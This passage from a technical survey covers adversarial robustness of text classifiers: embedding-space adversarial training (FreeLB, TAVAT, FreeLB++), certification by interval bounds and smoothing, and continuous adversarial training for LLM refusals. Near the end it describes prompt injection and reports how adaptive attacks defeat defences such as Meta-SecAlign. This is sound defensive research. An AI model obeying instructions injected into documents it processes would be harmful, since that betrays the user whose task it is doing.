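A language model can assess far more texts than a panel of readers can, but the attack may mislead it too. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, present a synonym attack that uses only the classifier's predicted labels. They report that a language model rated the attack's texts as better at preserving meaning and easier to understand. This comparison does not show how many of the texts still deserve their original label. The six models they attack include large language models such as LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o, so the same edits could also mislead a language model used to assess the texts.

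## Training classifiers on perturbed embeddings

An attack that finds damaging perturbations can also supply training data. In embedding-space adversarial training, the program perturbs each text's embeddings to raise the loss, keeps the original label, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed point. It doesn't need to turn the perturbed embeddings back into words. Researchers have used this method both to reduce errors on ordinary text and to resist text attacks. These goals need separate tests, because a classifier that makes fewer errors on unaltered reviews can still misclassify a review when one word is replaced with a synonym.

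### The adversarial and virtual adversarial losses

Miyato and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to train text classifiers this way. They take a single FGM step r with a whole-text budget, starting from the vector s that holds all the embeddings of a review. With p(y | s) as the probability of the correct label y, the adversarial loss is the average loss at the perturbed points of N labelled reviews,

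L_adv = −(1/N) · Σ log p(y_n | s_n + r_n),

and training minimizes the sum of this and the ordinary loss. The program computes a new r at every training step, since the weights keep changing, but treats r as a constant while it computes the gradient for the weights.

In the small classifier, the worst perturbation of length ε lowers the margin m by ε‖w‖₂, where w = (3, 4). The adversarial loss for one review is therefore

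ln(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₂))).

With ε = 0.5, "good" moves from (1, 1) to (0.7, 0.6), the margin falls from 5 to 2.5, and the loss rises from 0.0067 to 0.079. The training gradient for the weights is about seven times as large at the new point, so a review the classifier already labels confidently still influences the weights.

In ordinary training, a classifier can lower its loss on every review it classifies correctly by doubling all its scores, which leaves the boundary where it was. Under the adversarial formula, doubling the scores raises the loss on any review closer to the boundary than ε, because the review's perturbed margin is negative and doubling makes it more negative. The adversarial loss on that review can fall below ln 2 (about 0.69) only if the review and the boundary move further apart.

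The virtual adversarial loss needs no label. It compares the classifier's own probabilities before and after the perturbation, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise:

KL[p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + r)].

Training can therefore use unlabelled reviews as well. But the divergence is at its minimum at r = 0, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction for an attack. Miyato and colleagues therefore add a small random vector first, compute the gradient at that point, and take a step of length ε along it. In the small classifier this step is parallel to (3, 4), but the random vector determines whether it points towards the boundary or away from it. For "good" and ε = 0.5, the divergence is 0.055 if the step is towards the boundary but only 0.011 if it is away from it.

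### Fewer errors on ordinary text

Miyato and colleagues tested both losses on IMDB, using 25,000 labelled reviews for training, 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and 25,000 reviews for testing. Every classifier started from a network pretrained to predict words in the labelled and unlabelled reviews. As a control, they replaced the adversarial perturbations with random noise.

| Training | Unlabelled reviews in the loss | Test error |
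|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | no | 7.39% |
| Random noise | no | 7.20% |
| Random noise | yes | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | no | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | yes | 5.91% |
| Both losses | yes | 6.09% |

The drop from 7.39% to 5.91% means about 370 fewer errors. With it, a fairly simple network roughly matched the best earlier result, 5.94%, which came from a more elaborate network.

Noise does less because a random direction in about 61,000 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the gradient, with a typical cosine of around 0.004. A random step of length 5 therefore moves the review only about 0.02 along the gradient. With the unlabelled reviews, noise still lowered the error by 0.61 points, compared with 1.48 for virtual adversarial training. Part of the gain from virtual adversarial training therefore probably comes from training for consistent predictions on more reviews, whatever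 the direction of the perturbation.

The method also helped on product reviews, news topics and encyclopedia entries. But on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film-review snippets, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while adversarial training lowered it to 16.8% and both losses together lowered it to 16.6%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that having so many more unlabelled texts than labelled ones (7.9 million against fewer than 10,000) made training favour stable predictions over correct ones.

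Training also changed the embeddings. "Bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" in the baseline, but the 19th after adversarial training and the 21st after virtual adversarial training. One would expect this if the loss penalizes the classifier when a small move in embedding space changes its label. Training therefore reduces the antonym problem, at least for words that matter to the task.

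Miyato and colleagues propose the method only as regularization, which keeps a classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training texts. They explicitly do not offer it as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. They did not test it against text attacks. Swapping a word also moves an embedding, though, so a classifier that tolerates perturbed embeddings might tolerate some swapped words too.

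### Getting more from each step: FreeLB

PGD finds stronger perturbations than a single FGM step, but K steps take about K times the computation. FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, gets more out of that computation. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the perturbation can also deliver the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. Standard PGD training uses only the weight gradient at the final perturbation. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all the steps and then makes one update:

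θ ← θ − τ · (1/K) · Σ ∇_θ L(X + δ_t, y), summed over t = 0, …, K − 1.

Here θ stands for the weights, τ for the learning rate, X for the text's embeddings, and δ_t for the perturbation after t steps. The update is equivalent to training on a batch K times as large, in which each text appears at K stages of the attack. With K = 3, a third of the update comes from the random starting perturbation, and the rest from the perturbations after one and two steps.

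An earlier shortcut, FreeAT, updates the weights after every step instead, so each perturbation comes from a gradient computed for weights that have since changed. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, causes a similar mismatch because each step attacks a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore switch off the same units throughout the K steps. This raised the median accuracy of RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative of BERT, from 87.1% to 88.1% on RTE, a small inference task, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training.

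Training on perturbed embeddings modestly improves performance on ordinary text. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8.

Zhu and colleagues set security aside, but they call their embedding adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text. This claim holds only when the budget is large enough to cover the word swaps that the text attacker may make. The embedding adversary can reach points that match no text, but a small budget excludes most of the points that do. In the small classifier, a budget of 0.5 around "good" includes neither "decent" nor "bad", so training within that budget never includes a complete word swap.

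They measured robustness only in embedding space, as the largest rise in loss that 2,000 PGD steps found near each text. On RTE the median rise was 0.00051 after ordinary training, 0.00047 after PGD training and 0.00030 after FreeLB. On CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, the rise was about 20 times as large after PGD training as after ordinary training, and less than a quarter as large after FreeLB. These figures cover only texts that all three models labelled correctly, and the search radii were small enough for at least one of the adversarially trained models to keep its labels. The results are therefore evidence of a smoother loss close to the texts, but they provide little evidence about perturbations as large as a word swap.

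### Perturbations that remember tokens: TAVAT

FreeLB starts each perturbation at random, although a word such as "good" may need much the same perturbation in every review. TAVAT, by Li and Qiu, stores one perturbation vector for each token in the vocabulary. When a token appears in a batch, TAVAT starts from its stored vector and saves the updated one after K steps. It also scales each token's perturbation and adds a second, randomly started perturbation, like FreeLB's, to the same embeddings.

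BERT's accuracy on the RTE development set was 63.5% after ordinary training, 70.0% with FreeLB and 74.0% with TAVAT. TAVAT reached 73.0% without the stored vectors and 72.5% without the token-level scaling. On GLUE's hidden test set, the gap was much smaller, with 71.0% for TAVAT and 70.1% for FreeLB. Some of TAVAT's advantage may come from longer perturbations, because it adds two perturbations that each have a limit of ε, and their sum can be up to twice as long as FreeLB's.

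A further experiment suggests that TAVAT's stored vectors can improve accuracy by giving BERT better initial embeddings, even without training it to resist perturbations. Li and Qiu added the vectors from a finished TAVAT run to BERT's original embeddings and trained BERT in the ordinary way. Accuracy on RTE rose from 63.5% to 72.0%, which was most of the gain from full TAVAT training. Vectors from a different task, CoLA, raised it to 70.0%.

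Li and Qiu also tested TAVAT against one text attack, TextFooler, on IMDB. Accuracy under attack rose only from 13.6% to 15.8%, though the attack needed nearly twice as many queries and changed 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1%. The result is hard to rely on because they report a clean accuracy of 98.9% for TAVAT in this test but 95.7% in their main results.

### Longer perturbations as a defence against word swaps

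*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reported a much larger test, which compared ten existing defences under the same attacks. The attacks could replace up to 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a film review, with at most 50 candidates per word. The rewritten text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, and the cap on queries grew with the text's length. No defence had access to the attacker's list of synonyms.

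They also built FreeLB++, a variant that removes FreeLB's limit on the length of the perturbation and takes more steps (30 on AG's News and 10 on IMDB). The table gives BERT's accuracy for some of the methods. "Attacked texts added" means the training data included the output of text attacks. Results under a third attack, TextBugger, showed largely the same pattern as those under TextFooler.

| Training | News, unaltered | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
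|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| TAVAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 45.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

Training on embeddings improved resistance to real text attacks, and FreeLB++ helped most in three of the four attack columns. The exception is BERT-Attack on news, where FreeLB++ did two points worse than FreeLB. With 1,000 texts per test, that gap could be chance, but there is clearly no gain over FreeLB. FreeLB++ also improved accuracy on unaltered text.

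Embedding perturbations have a practical advantage because they don't require guessing which words the attacker will use. Three of the other defences train on synonyms or substitute them at random. When Li and colleagues gave these three the attacker's synonym list, the defences' accuracy on news under TextFooler attack rose by 11 to 16 points, to between 39.0% and 46.6%. FreeLB++, which perturbs embeddings, reached 51.5% without a list.

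A separate experiment, apparently also on news, varied only the limit on the perturbation's length.

| Limit on length | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| None | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Without a limit on perturbation size, PGD and FreeLB defend about equally well against TextFooler. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from larger perturbations, and FreeLB's gradient averaging seems to add little.

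"None" is a slightly misleading label because each step has length at most α, so t steps starting near zero cannot make the perturbation much longer than tα. Li and colleagues derive this bound, which explains why a limit of 1 gives exactly the same results as no limit. FreeLB++ replaces a tight limit with a looser one that depends on the number and size of the steps.

Accuracy on unaltered text peaked at five steps. Accuracy under attack peaked later, at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD without a limit, and then fell. Li and colleagues suggest that very large perturbations produce training examples too unlike real text.

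The small classifier shows why the perturbation budget needs an upper limit. The embeddings of "good" and "bad" are 2.41 apart, so if the budget exceeds 1.20, the discs around them overlap, and no classifier can label every point in one disc "favourable" and every point in the other "unfavourable". Training can move the two embeddings apart, as it did for Miyato and colleagues, but real vocabularies have thousands of such pairs, and the embeddings cannot all move apart without limit.

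Accuracy under attack counts a prediction as correct if it matches the original label, even if the attack has changed what the text means. In the studies described earlier, readers often gave BERT-Attack's texts a different label. Some of the measured robustness could therefore be insensitivity to words that should affect the label. The classifiers' high accuracy on unaltered text makes severe insensitivity unlikely, but Li and colleagues did not have readers check the attacked texts that counted as correctly classified.

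### When the perturbation reaches another word

In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran FreeLB++ for many steps on a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods and mapped the perturbed embeddings back to tokens. "Already lost out on the majors" had become "strong lost partners love the majors", but the text would still be used in training as the same news item with the same label. They report that so many steps, with frequent changes of token, make adversarial training worse, which matches the decline that Li and colleagues had found.

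The Woods example used about 30 steps of size 5, which allows a total length of up to 150, far outside the useful range. In Li and colleagues' experiment with different limits, raising the limit above 1 changed nothing, so no perturbation can have needed a length greater than 1. BERT's most frequent words are on average 0.77 from their three nearest neighbours, so a token has to move about 0.39 towards such a neighbour before it rounds to it. A perturbation of length 1 across the whole text could do that to at most six tokens. The Woods example therefore doesn't show that FreeLB++ normally trains on garbled text.

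The retest of FreeLB++ by Formento and colleagues is the more serious challenge. They attacked BERT on single sentences from film reviews.

| Training | Unaltered | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 13.8% | 21.2% | 32.6% | 5.8% |
| FreeLB++ | 84.2% | 16.4% | 26.6% | 32.4% | 3.8% |
| SemRoDe, trained on TextFooler's texts | 85.8% | 39.0% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 28.6% |

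Here FreeLB++ gained only 2.6 points against TextFooler, compared with 32 points on news in the earlier benchmark. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test sentences, and a 2.6-point difference could be due to chance in a sample that small. The gain was larger with RoBERTa, from 12.0% to 20.0%, but still far below the earlier one.

Several differences could explain the gap. A single sentence has few words, so replacing one changes a large part of it. The attacks required a similarity of only 0.5, against 0.84 in the earlier benchmark. This lower threshold allows replacements further from the original meaning and probably produces more texts whose original label is no longer correct. The best number and size of steps may also differ between datasets. The large gains from FreeLB++ do not always carry over to a new dataset and attack.

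SemRoDe's own method trains on real text. It attacks 10% of the training texts with an ordinary word-swapping attack, then penalizes any difference between the distributions of the network's output features for original and attacked texts. Training on TextFooler's swaps also helped against the other three attacks, which choose their replacement words differently. The penalty seems to matter more than the attacked texts, because adding TextFooler's texts to the training set without the penalty left accuracy under TextFooler at 11.8%, below that of ordinary training.

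For a classifier of BERT's size, perturbing embeddings doesn't necessarily save training time, although the usual argument for it is that it avoids a slow search for words. Formento and colleagues found that training with FreeLB++ took 12.7 times as long as ordinary training, while SemRoDe took 3.4 times as long, including the time to generate its attacked texts. SemRoDe runs its attack once on a tenth of the data, whereas FreeLB++ repeats its many steps for every batch.

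### FreeLB on an 8-billion-parameter model

Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, used FreeLB as a baseline on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The tasks were claim checking (FEVER), questions that need several facts (HotpotQA), and multiple-choice questions about common sense (CSQA) and social situations (SIQA). FreeLB took three steps with a budget of 0.15 to 0.6. The text attacks mixed character edits with word swaps.

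| Task | Unaltered, no defence | Unaltered, FreeLB | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8% | 76.3% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| HotpotQA | 44.0% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 43.8% |
| CSQA | 68.1% | 74.1% | 48.0% | 22.1% |
| SIQA | 52.6% | 82.1% | 40.6% | 65.0% |

FreeLB improved accuracy on unaltered text in all four tasks, but it sometimes raised and sometimes lowered accuracy under attack. On CSQA, which offers five answers per question, accuracy under attack fell to about the level of random guessing. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that training with continuous perturbations does not consistently protect against attacks on tokens.

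The favourable results include gains of 25 to 30 points on unaltered text, far more than FreeLB's usual one or two, so the undefended model may have differed from the FreeLB model in more than the lack of perturbations. Comparing how far the attacks lowered each model's accuracy partly allows for this. On FEVER, accuracy fell by 27 points for the undefended model and 9 for the FreeLB model, a clear improvement. On SIQA, it fell by 12 and 17 points respectively, so the FreeLB model's higher accuracy under attack comes entirely from its higher starting point. The HotpotQA figures are also odd, because the undefended model did better on attacked questions than on unaltered ones.

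Removing the strongest shared direction from the model's internal vectors for each text worked better than FreeLB under attack on all four tasks, with accuracies of 70.5% to 76.3%. The hybrid system in the paper's title combines this defence with two that can refuse to answer. Its best version refused 81% to 97% of the attacked questions and was right on 79.9% to 94.1% of the rest, so these accuracies are not comparable with FreeLB's.

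Abouzaid and colleagues also trained on all four tasks together and tested on questions about aerospace engineering and climate science. FreeLB raised accuracy under attack from 27.0% to 34.2% on climate questions but left it almost unchanged on aerospace questions, at 45.5% against 45.0%. They did not test whether the longer perturbations of FreeLB++ would have helped.

### Language models that follow instructions

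Saving computation is a stronger reason to train on perturbed embeddings for chatbots and other language models that follow instructions, because an attacker can write almost anything and finding a strong adversarial text can take a long search. Continuous adversarial training avoids this search by using PGD on embeddings. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) describes the method. It perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request, within a separate L2 ball for each token, to make a harmful reply more likely, then trains the model to prefer a safe reply to the perturbed request. Training on ordinary requests at the same time keeps the model useful. Fu and Wang cite several papers from 2024 and 2025 in which this method protected models against attacks written as real text, with much less computation than training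 on such texts.

Fu and Wang offer a theory of why training on perturbed embeddings works. They analyze a linear transformer, a simplified network that receives N worked examples (x_i, y_i) of a linear rule and predicts y for a new x. An embedding matrix W maps each x_i to W x_i, and training adds a perturbation of length up to ε to each embedded example. At test time, the attacker changes some of the x_i before they are embedded. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the model's error under this attack, and the bound falls as ε grows.

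A rough argument explains the connection. A change d in the input becomes a change W d in the embedding. The length of W d is at most the length of d times the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. If this bound is below ε, training has already covered the change. The bound also favours singular values that are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang add a penalty on the variance of the singular values. They report a better balance between safety and usefulness on six language models.

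However, the theory doesn't address the main difficulty with text, which is that tokens are discrete. It treats each input x_i as a vector of real numbers that an attacker can shift by any small amount. If x_i were a one-hot vector, the smallest possible change would replace one token with another, and training would cover that change only if ε were at least the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. A falling upper bound also doesn't prove that the error itself falls. The theory makes the transfer from embeddings to inputs plausible in a continuous setting, but the case for real text still depends on experiments.

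In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) train models against prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a document or web page that the model is processing for someone else. Optimizing input embeddings during training was faster than searching for words, but they did not find it effective.

How well a defence appears to work here depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on simple injections, failed on only 1.8% of test cases when the attacks used fixed templates, but on 84.6% to 95.1% when attackers adapted their wording to the model.

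Chen and colleagues reduced attack success much further by searching for strong injections in real text, trying 240 candidates for each training example, and by changing the training loss. The same adaptive attacks then succeeded between 7.0% and 12.3% of the time. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, but the resulting texts can be reused, and they also protected a 27-billion-parameter model with no further search.

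The two lines of work also set the model different tasks. In the studies that Fu and Wang build on, the user is the attacker and the model should refuse a harmful request. In prompt injection, the user is harmless, and the model should carry out the user's task while ignoring an instruction that might be acceptable if the user had given it. A harmful request may keep enough of its meaning when perturbed for the model to learn to refuse it. Resisting injection depends on where an instruction appears, and an attacker can phrase it in ways that are far from any single starting text. Perturbing embeddings may well work for refusals and fail for injections. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model both ways, with equal computation, and attack each version with text adapted to it.

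## What robustness measured on embeddings says about real text attacks

We need extra assumptions to judge a classifier's vulnerability to text attacks from its accuracy under an embedding attack. Concluding that the classifier is vulnerable because the embedding attack succeeds requires different assumptions from concluding that it is safe because the attack fails.

### When an embedding attack succeeds

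In the small classifier, the embedding of "good" is at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary. A perturbation of length 1.05 in the direction of steepest descent lowers the margin from 5 to −0.25, so the embedding attack succeeds. But no valid text attack exists at this position, because replacing "good" with "decent" doesn't change the predicted label, and replacing it with "bad" changes the correct label as well as the predicted one.

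Suppose the vocabulary gains the word "passable", with the embedding (0.3, 0.1), and readers still count "dessert was passable" as a grudgingly favourable review. Its margin is 0.9 + 0.4 − 2 = −0.7, so replacing "good" with "passable" is a valid text attack. Every embedding attack on "good" still gives the same result, because the weights and the embedding of "good" haven't changed and these attacks don't depend on which other words are in the vocabulary.

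Embedding distances can even rank two classifiers in the wrong order. An example is the small classifier and a second one that uses the same embeddings but has the margin e1 − e2 + 0.1.

| Word | Embedding | Margin 3·e1 + 4·e2 − 2 | Margin e1 − e2 + 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | 5 | 0.1 |
| decent | (1.5, 0.4) | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| passable | (0.3, 0.1) | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| bad | (−0.8, −0.6) | −6.8 | −0.1 |

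The embedding of "good" is at a distance of 1 from the original classifier's decision boundary and only 0.07 from the new classifier's. By this measure the original is 14 times as robust, yet it mislabels a synonym, while the new classifier labels all four words correctly.

Real vocabularies have thousands of words, and a boundary that passes very close to many of them probably separates some from their synonyms. A short distance to the boundary is therefore a good reason to search for a text attack, but searching is the only way to find out whether one exists. Results on embeddings and on text can differ greatly. On one of Gong and colleagues' news tasks, rounding the perturbed embeddings to real words undid nearly all of FGSM's success at the smallest step.

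### When embedding attacks fail

A failed embedding attack implies that the classifier is safe from real text attacks if two conditions hold. The region the attack searches must contain the embeddings of every text the attacker may submit, and the margin must be positive everywhere in that region. Showing that the margin is positive everywhere takes a proof or an exhaustive search.

"Passable" breaks the covering condition because it is 1.14 away from "good", and the label is stable within a radius of 1. A proof of robustness at a radius of 0.99 would be correct, but it wouldn't cover "passable", which an attacker could still post.

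Robustness to text attacks also needs proof, because a failed search can miss attacks that would succeed. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) measured how much a search can miss in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. They allowed up to three typos per sentence in film reviews, each replacing a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard, and compared HotFlip with a check of every possible combination, which for one sentence meant 1,436,026 versions.

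| Training | Unaltered | Under HotFlip | Under exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| On HotFlip's texts | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Verifiable training | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Training on HotFlip's output made the classifier seem almost immune to typos, but two thirds of that robustness disappeared under the full search. In one case HotFlip found no typo that changed the label, but changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" switched it from negative to positive. With synonyms instead of typos, the gap between HotFlip and the full search was small (76.8% against 74.6%), presumably because each sentence had at most 5,136 versions to search.

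A defence can also stop an attack by depriving it of information. SAFER, one of the defences that Li and colleagues compared, classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. Its accuracy on news under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the scores and 78.6% when it took a majority vote. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the attack works: it skips a word when no synonym lowers the score, and changing one word hardly affects the vote count. They recommend using averaged scores when comparing defences.

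### Why a ball rarely covers the permitted edits

An L2 ball around a whole text is a poor fit for word swaps. Li and colleagues let their attacks change 10% of the words in film reviews averaging 208 words, or about 20 words. If each swap moves a word by 0.77, the mean distance from BERT's most frequent words to their three nearest neighbours, 20 swaps together move the text by 0.77 × √20, or about 3.4, so a ball that covers them needs at least that radius.

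But the ball also lets a single word move by 3.4. Even the embeddings of BERT's rarer words have a mean length of only 1.45, so two words of typical length are at most 2.9 apart. The ball therefore contains nearly every swap of one word for another, including "good" for "bad", and a classifier that kept the same label everywhere in it would be wrong about some of them. A budget of 1 covers one swap of length 0.77 but not two, and Li and colleagues saw no further gain from training with larger budgets. Their defence cannot have guaranteed anything about attacks that change many more words, but it still helped against them, which suggests that it made the classifier smoother in general.

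*NLP Verification* (2024) describes this conflict as a trade-off between verifiability and generalizability. Roughly, small balls contain few real sentences, and enlarging them to include more makes them harder to verify. Regions built from rewordings of sentences did better than balls, partly because their size was better and partly because their shape fitted more closely.

Some edits lie outside any region of this kind. Inserting or deleting a word at the start of a review shifts all the others by one position, so almost every embedding in the stack changes. A misspelling can split one token into two or three, and a paraphrase may not match the original at any position. Adding the prefix "abandonware" roughly halved an LSTM's accuracy on news, and no guarantee about synonyms would rule out this attack, because it inserts a word.

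### Interval bound propagation

Both conditions can be met for a fixed list of synonyms. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) did this with interval bound propagation (IBP), as did a paper by Huang and colleagues in the same month. IBP computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit of the network, rather than a single number, and these limits hold for every permitted text.

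In the version of Jia and colleagues, the calculation begins with a box for each word. For every coordinate, the program takes the smallest and the largest value among the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. Since each word has its own box, the boxes together cover every combination of swaps. The program then passes the limits through the network. Suppose a unit computes a·x + b, and the inputs x have limits l and u. The limits of its output are

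a·(l + u)/2 + b ± |a|·(u − l)/2,

where |a| takes the absolute value of each weight. A nonlinearity that never decreases, such as ReLU, can be applied to the two limits directly. For a product of two units, as in an LSTM, the program checks the four products of their limits. If the lower limit of the final margin is positive, no combination of listed synonyms can change the label, and the text is certified.

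With "good" and "decent" as the permitted words, the box runs from 1 to 1.5 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 1 in the second. The formula gives 4.55 ± 1.95, so the margin lies between 2.6 and 6.5 and the review is certified. The lower limit occurs at the corner (1, 0.4), where there is no word, and the lowest margin for a real word is 4.1.

The empty corners can make certification fail even when no permitted word changes the prediction. For example, suppose "fine" is also permitted, at (0.1, 1) with a margin of 2.3. The table gives the lowest margin in each kind of region that covers the permitted words. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of their embeddings.

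| Region | good, decent | good, decent, fine |
|---|---|---|
| The words themselves | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Convex hull | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Box | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| L2 ball around "good" | 1.1 | 0.5 |

All three words are safe, but the box now has a corner at (0.1, 0.4), which is on the wrong side of the boundary. IBP may therefore fail to certify a text that is robust.

IBP's bounds get looser with depth because it does not track how units depend on one another. If two units both output e1, their difference is always zero. IBP uses only each unit's range, here 1 to 1.5, so it bounds the difference between −0.5 and 0.5. Later layers can amplify this error.

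The remedy is to train the classifier to keep the limits tight. Jia and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper limit on the loss, and gradually enlarged the boxes during training. They also passed the GloVe vectors through a trainable layer before drawing the boxes, so that training could move synonyms into compact groups. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of their development reviews.

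### What certification achieved on film reviews

Jia and colleagues tested 1,000 IMDB reviews, allowing each word to be replaced with any of up to eight neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings if the result was plausible under a language model. The median review had 10³¹ permitted versions. GeneticAttack gives an upper bound on accuracy against the worst permitted version of each review, and IBP gives a lower bound.

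| Training and network | Certified by IBP | Under GeneticAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CNN | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Random synonym swaps added, CNN | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| IBP, CNN | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| IBP, LSTM | 63.0% | 64.7% |

The true figure lies within a range of less than one point for the CNN trained with IBP, but could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% for the CNN trained on random swaps. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while GeneticAttack took more than three hours. Training with IBP reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

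Huang and colleagues let the attacker make at most δ substitutions, which a box for every word would ignore. Let x be the stack of original embeddings and d₁, d₂, … the changes that single substitutions make to it. Their region is the convex hull of x and the points x + δ·d₁, x + δ·d₂, and so on. It covers any δ substitutions at different positions, because

x + d₁ + … + d_δ = (1/δ) · [(x + δ·d₁) + … + (x + δ·d_δ)],

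which is an average of points in the hull. IBP starts only after the first layer. Ordinary classifiers were hard to certify in this way, but replacing their embeddings with counter-fitted ones, which bring synonyms closer together, raised the certified share by up to 33.2%.

Giving each group of synonyms a single embedding to avoid these problems can merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that if synonyms of synonyms also had to share an embedding, 19,122 of 50,000 words would end up in the same group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

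### Convex hulls of synonyms

In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on the worst points they could find in the convex hull of each word's synonyms, which is the smallest convex region containing the synonyms' embeddings. They represented each word by a weighted average of these embeddings, with softmax weights, and took gradient steps on the weights to raise the loss. They didn't need a projection step because softmax weights always give a point in the hull. An entropy penalty on the weights pushed each average towards a single real word.

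They compared training regions on the same LSTM and film reviews, using the substitution lists of GeneticAttack throughout.

| Region in training | Unaltered | GeneticAttack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| L2 ball around each word | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Box, with IBP | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Convex hull | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

The ball did badly even though Dong and colleagues tried radii from 0.1 to 1 and reported the best result. Its shape only partly explains this, because the hull and the box were built from the attacker's own lists and the ball was not. The hull also provides no certificate. In a deep network, gradient steps can miss the worst point, so these figures are still upper bounds.

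Much of the improvement comes from the embeddings themselves. When Dong and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM on frozen embeddings from their method, it scored 73.4% under GeneticAttack, compared with 7.9% on GloVe. An attacker gains little from replacing a word with one that the classifier represents in nearly the same way.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, had used the hull a year earlier and found another problem with coverage. Their classifier combines predictions for 16 random points in the hulls of the words it receives. If an attacker has replaced "good" with "decent", these points come from the hull of "decent", which may include words that are not synonyms of "good". They therefore trained on a larger hull that includes synonyms of synonyms. Without this extension, accuracy under GeneticAttack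 fell by 45 points. Their LSTM, which also had no certificate, scored 77.2% under the attack and 88.2% on unaltered reviews, compared with 64.3% and 76.8% for IBP.

These defences depend on knowing the attacker's synonym list. When Li and colleagues gave attacker and defender different lists, Dong and colleagues' hull method scored 19.4% on IMDB under TextFooler, while FreeLB, which uses no list, scored 29.4%. Li and colleagues note that, for words in both lists, the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. Coverage depends instead on what share of the attacker's synonyms the defender's list contains.

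### Certification since 2022

Interval bound propagation (IBP) has not scaled well. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applied it to BERT without getting a usable result, because the intervals grow exponentially with the model's depth. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, ahead of the next-best method by 7.2% and 6.8%.

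For large models, the main alternative is randomized smoothing, which treats the network as a black box. It runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. *CluCERT* (2025) applies this to large language models by masking some words at random and replacing them with similar ones.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when the program only masks words. Suppose it keeps 4 random words of a 40-word news item and the attacker has changed 2 words. The chance that it keeps neither changed word is (36 × 35)/(40 × 39), or 0.81, and in those cases the network receives the same input as before the attack. The probability of any label can therefore change by at most 0.19. If the original label had a probability of 0.70, it still has at least 0.51 after the attack, so the prediction doesn't change. In practice the program estimates the probabilities from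 samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

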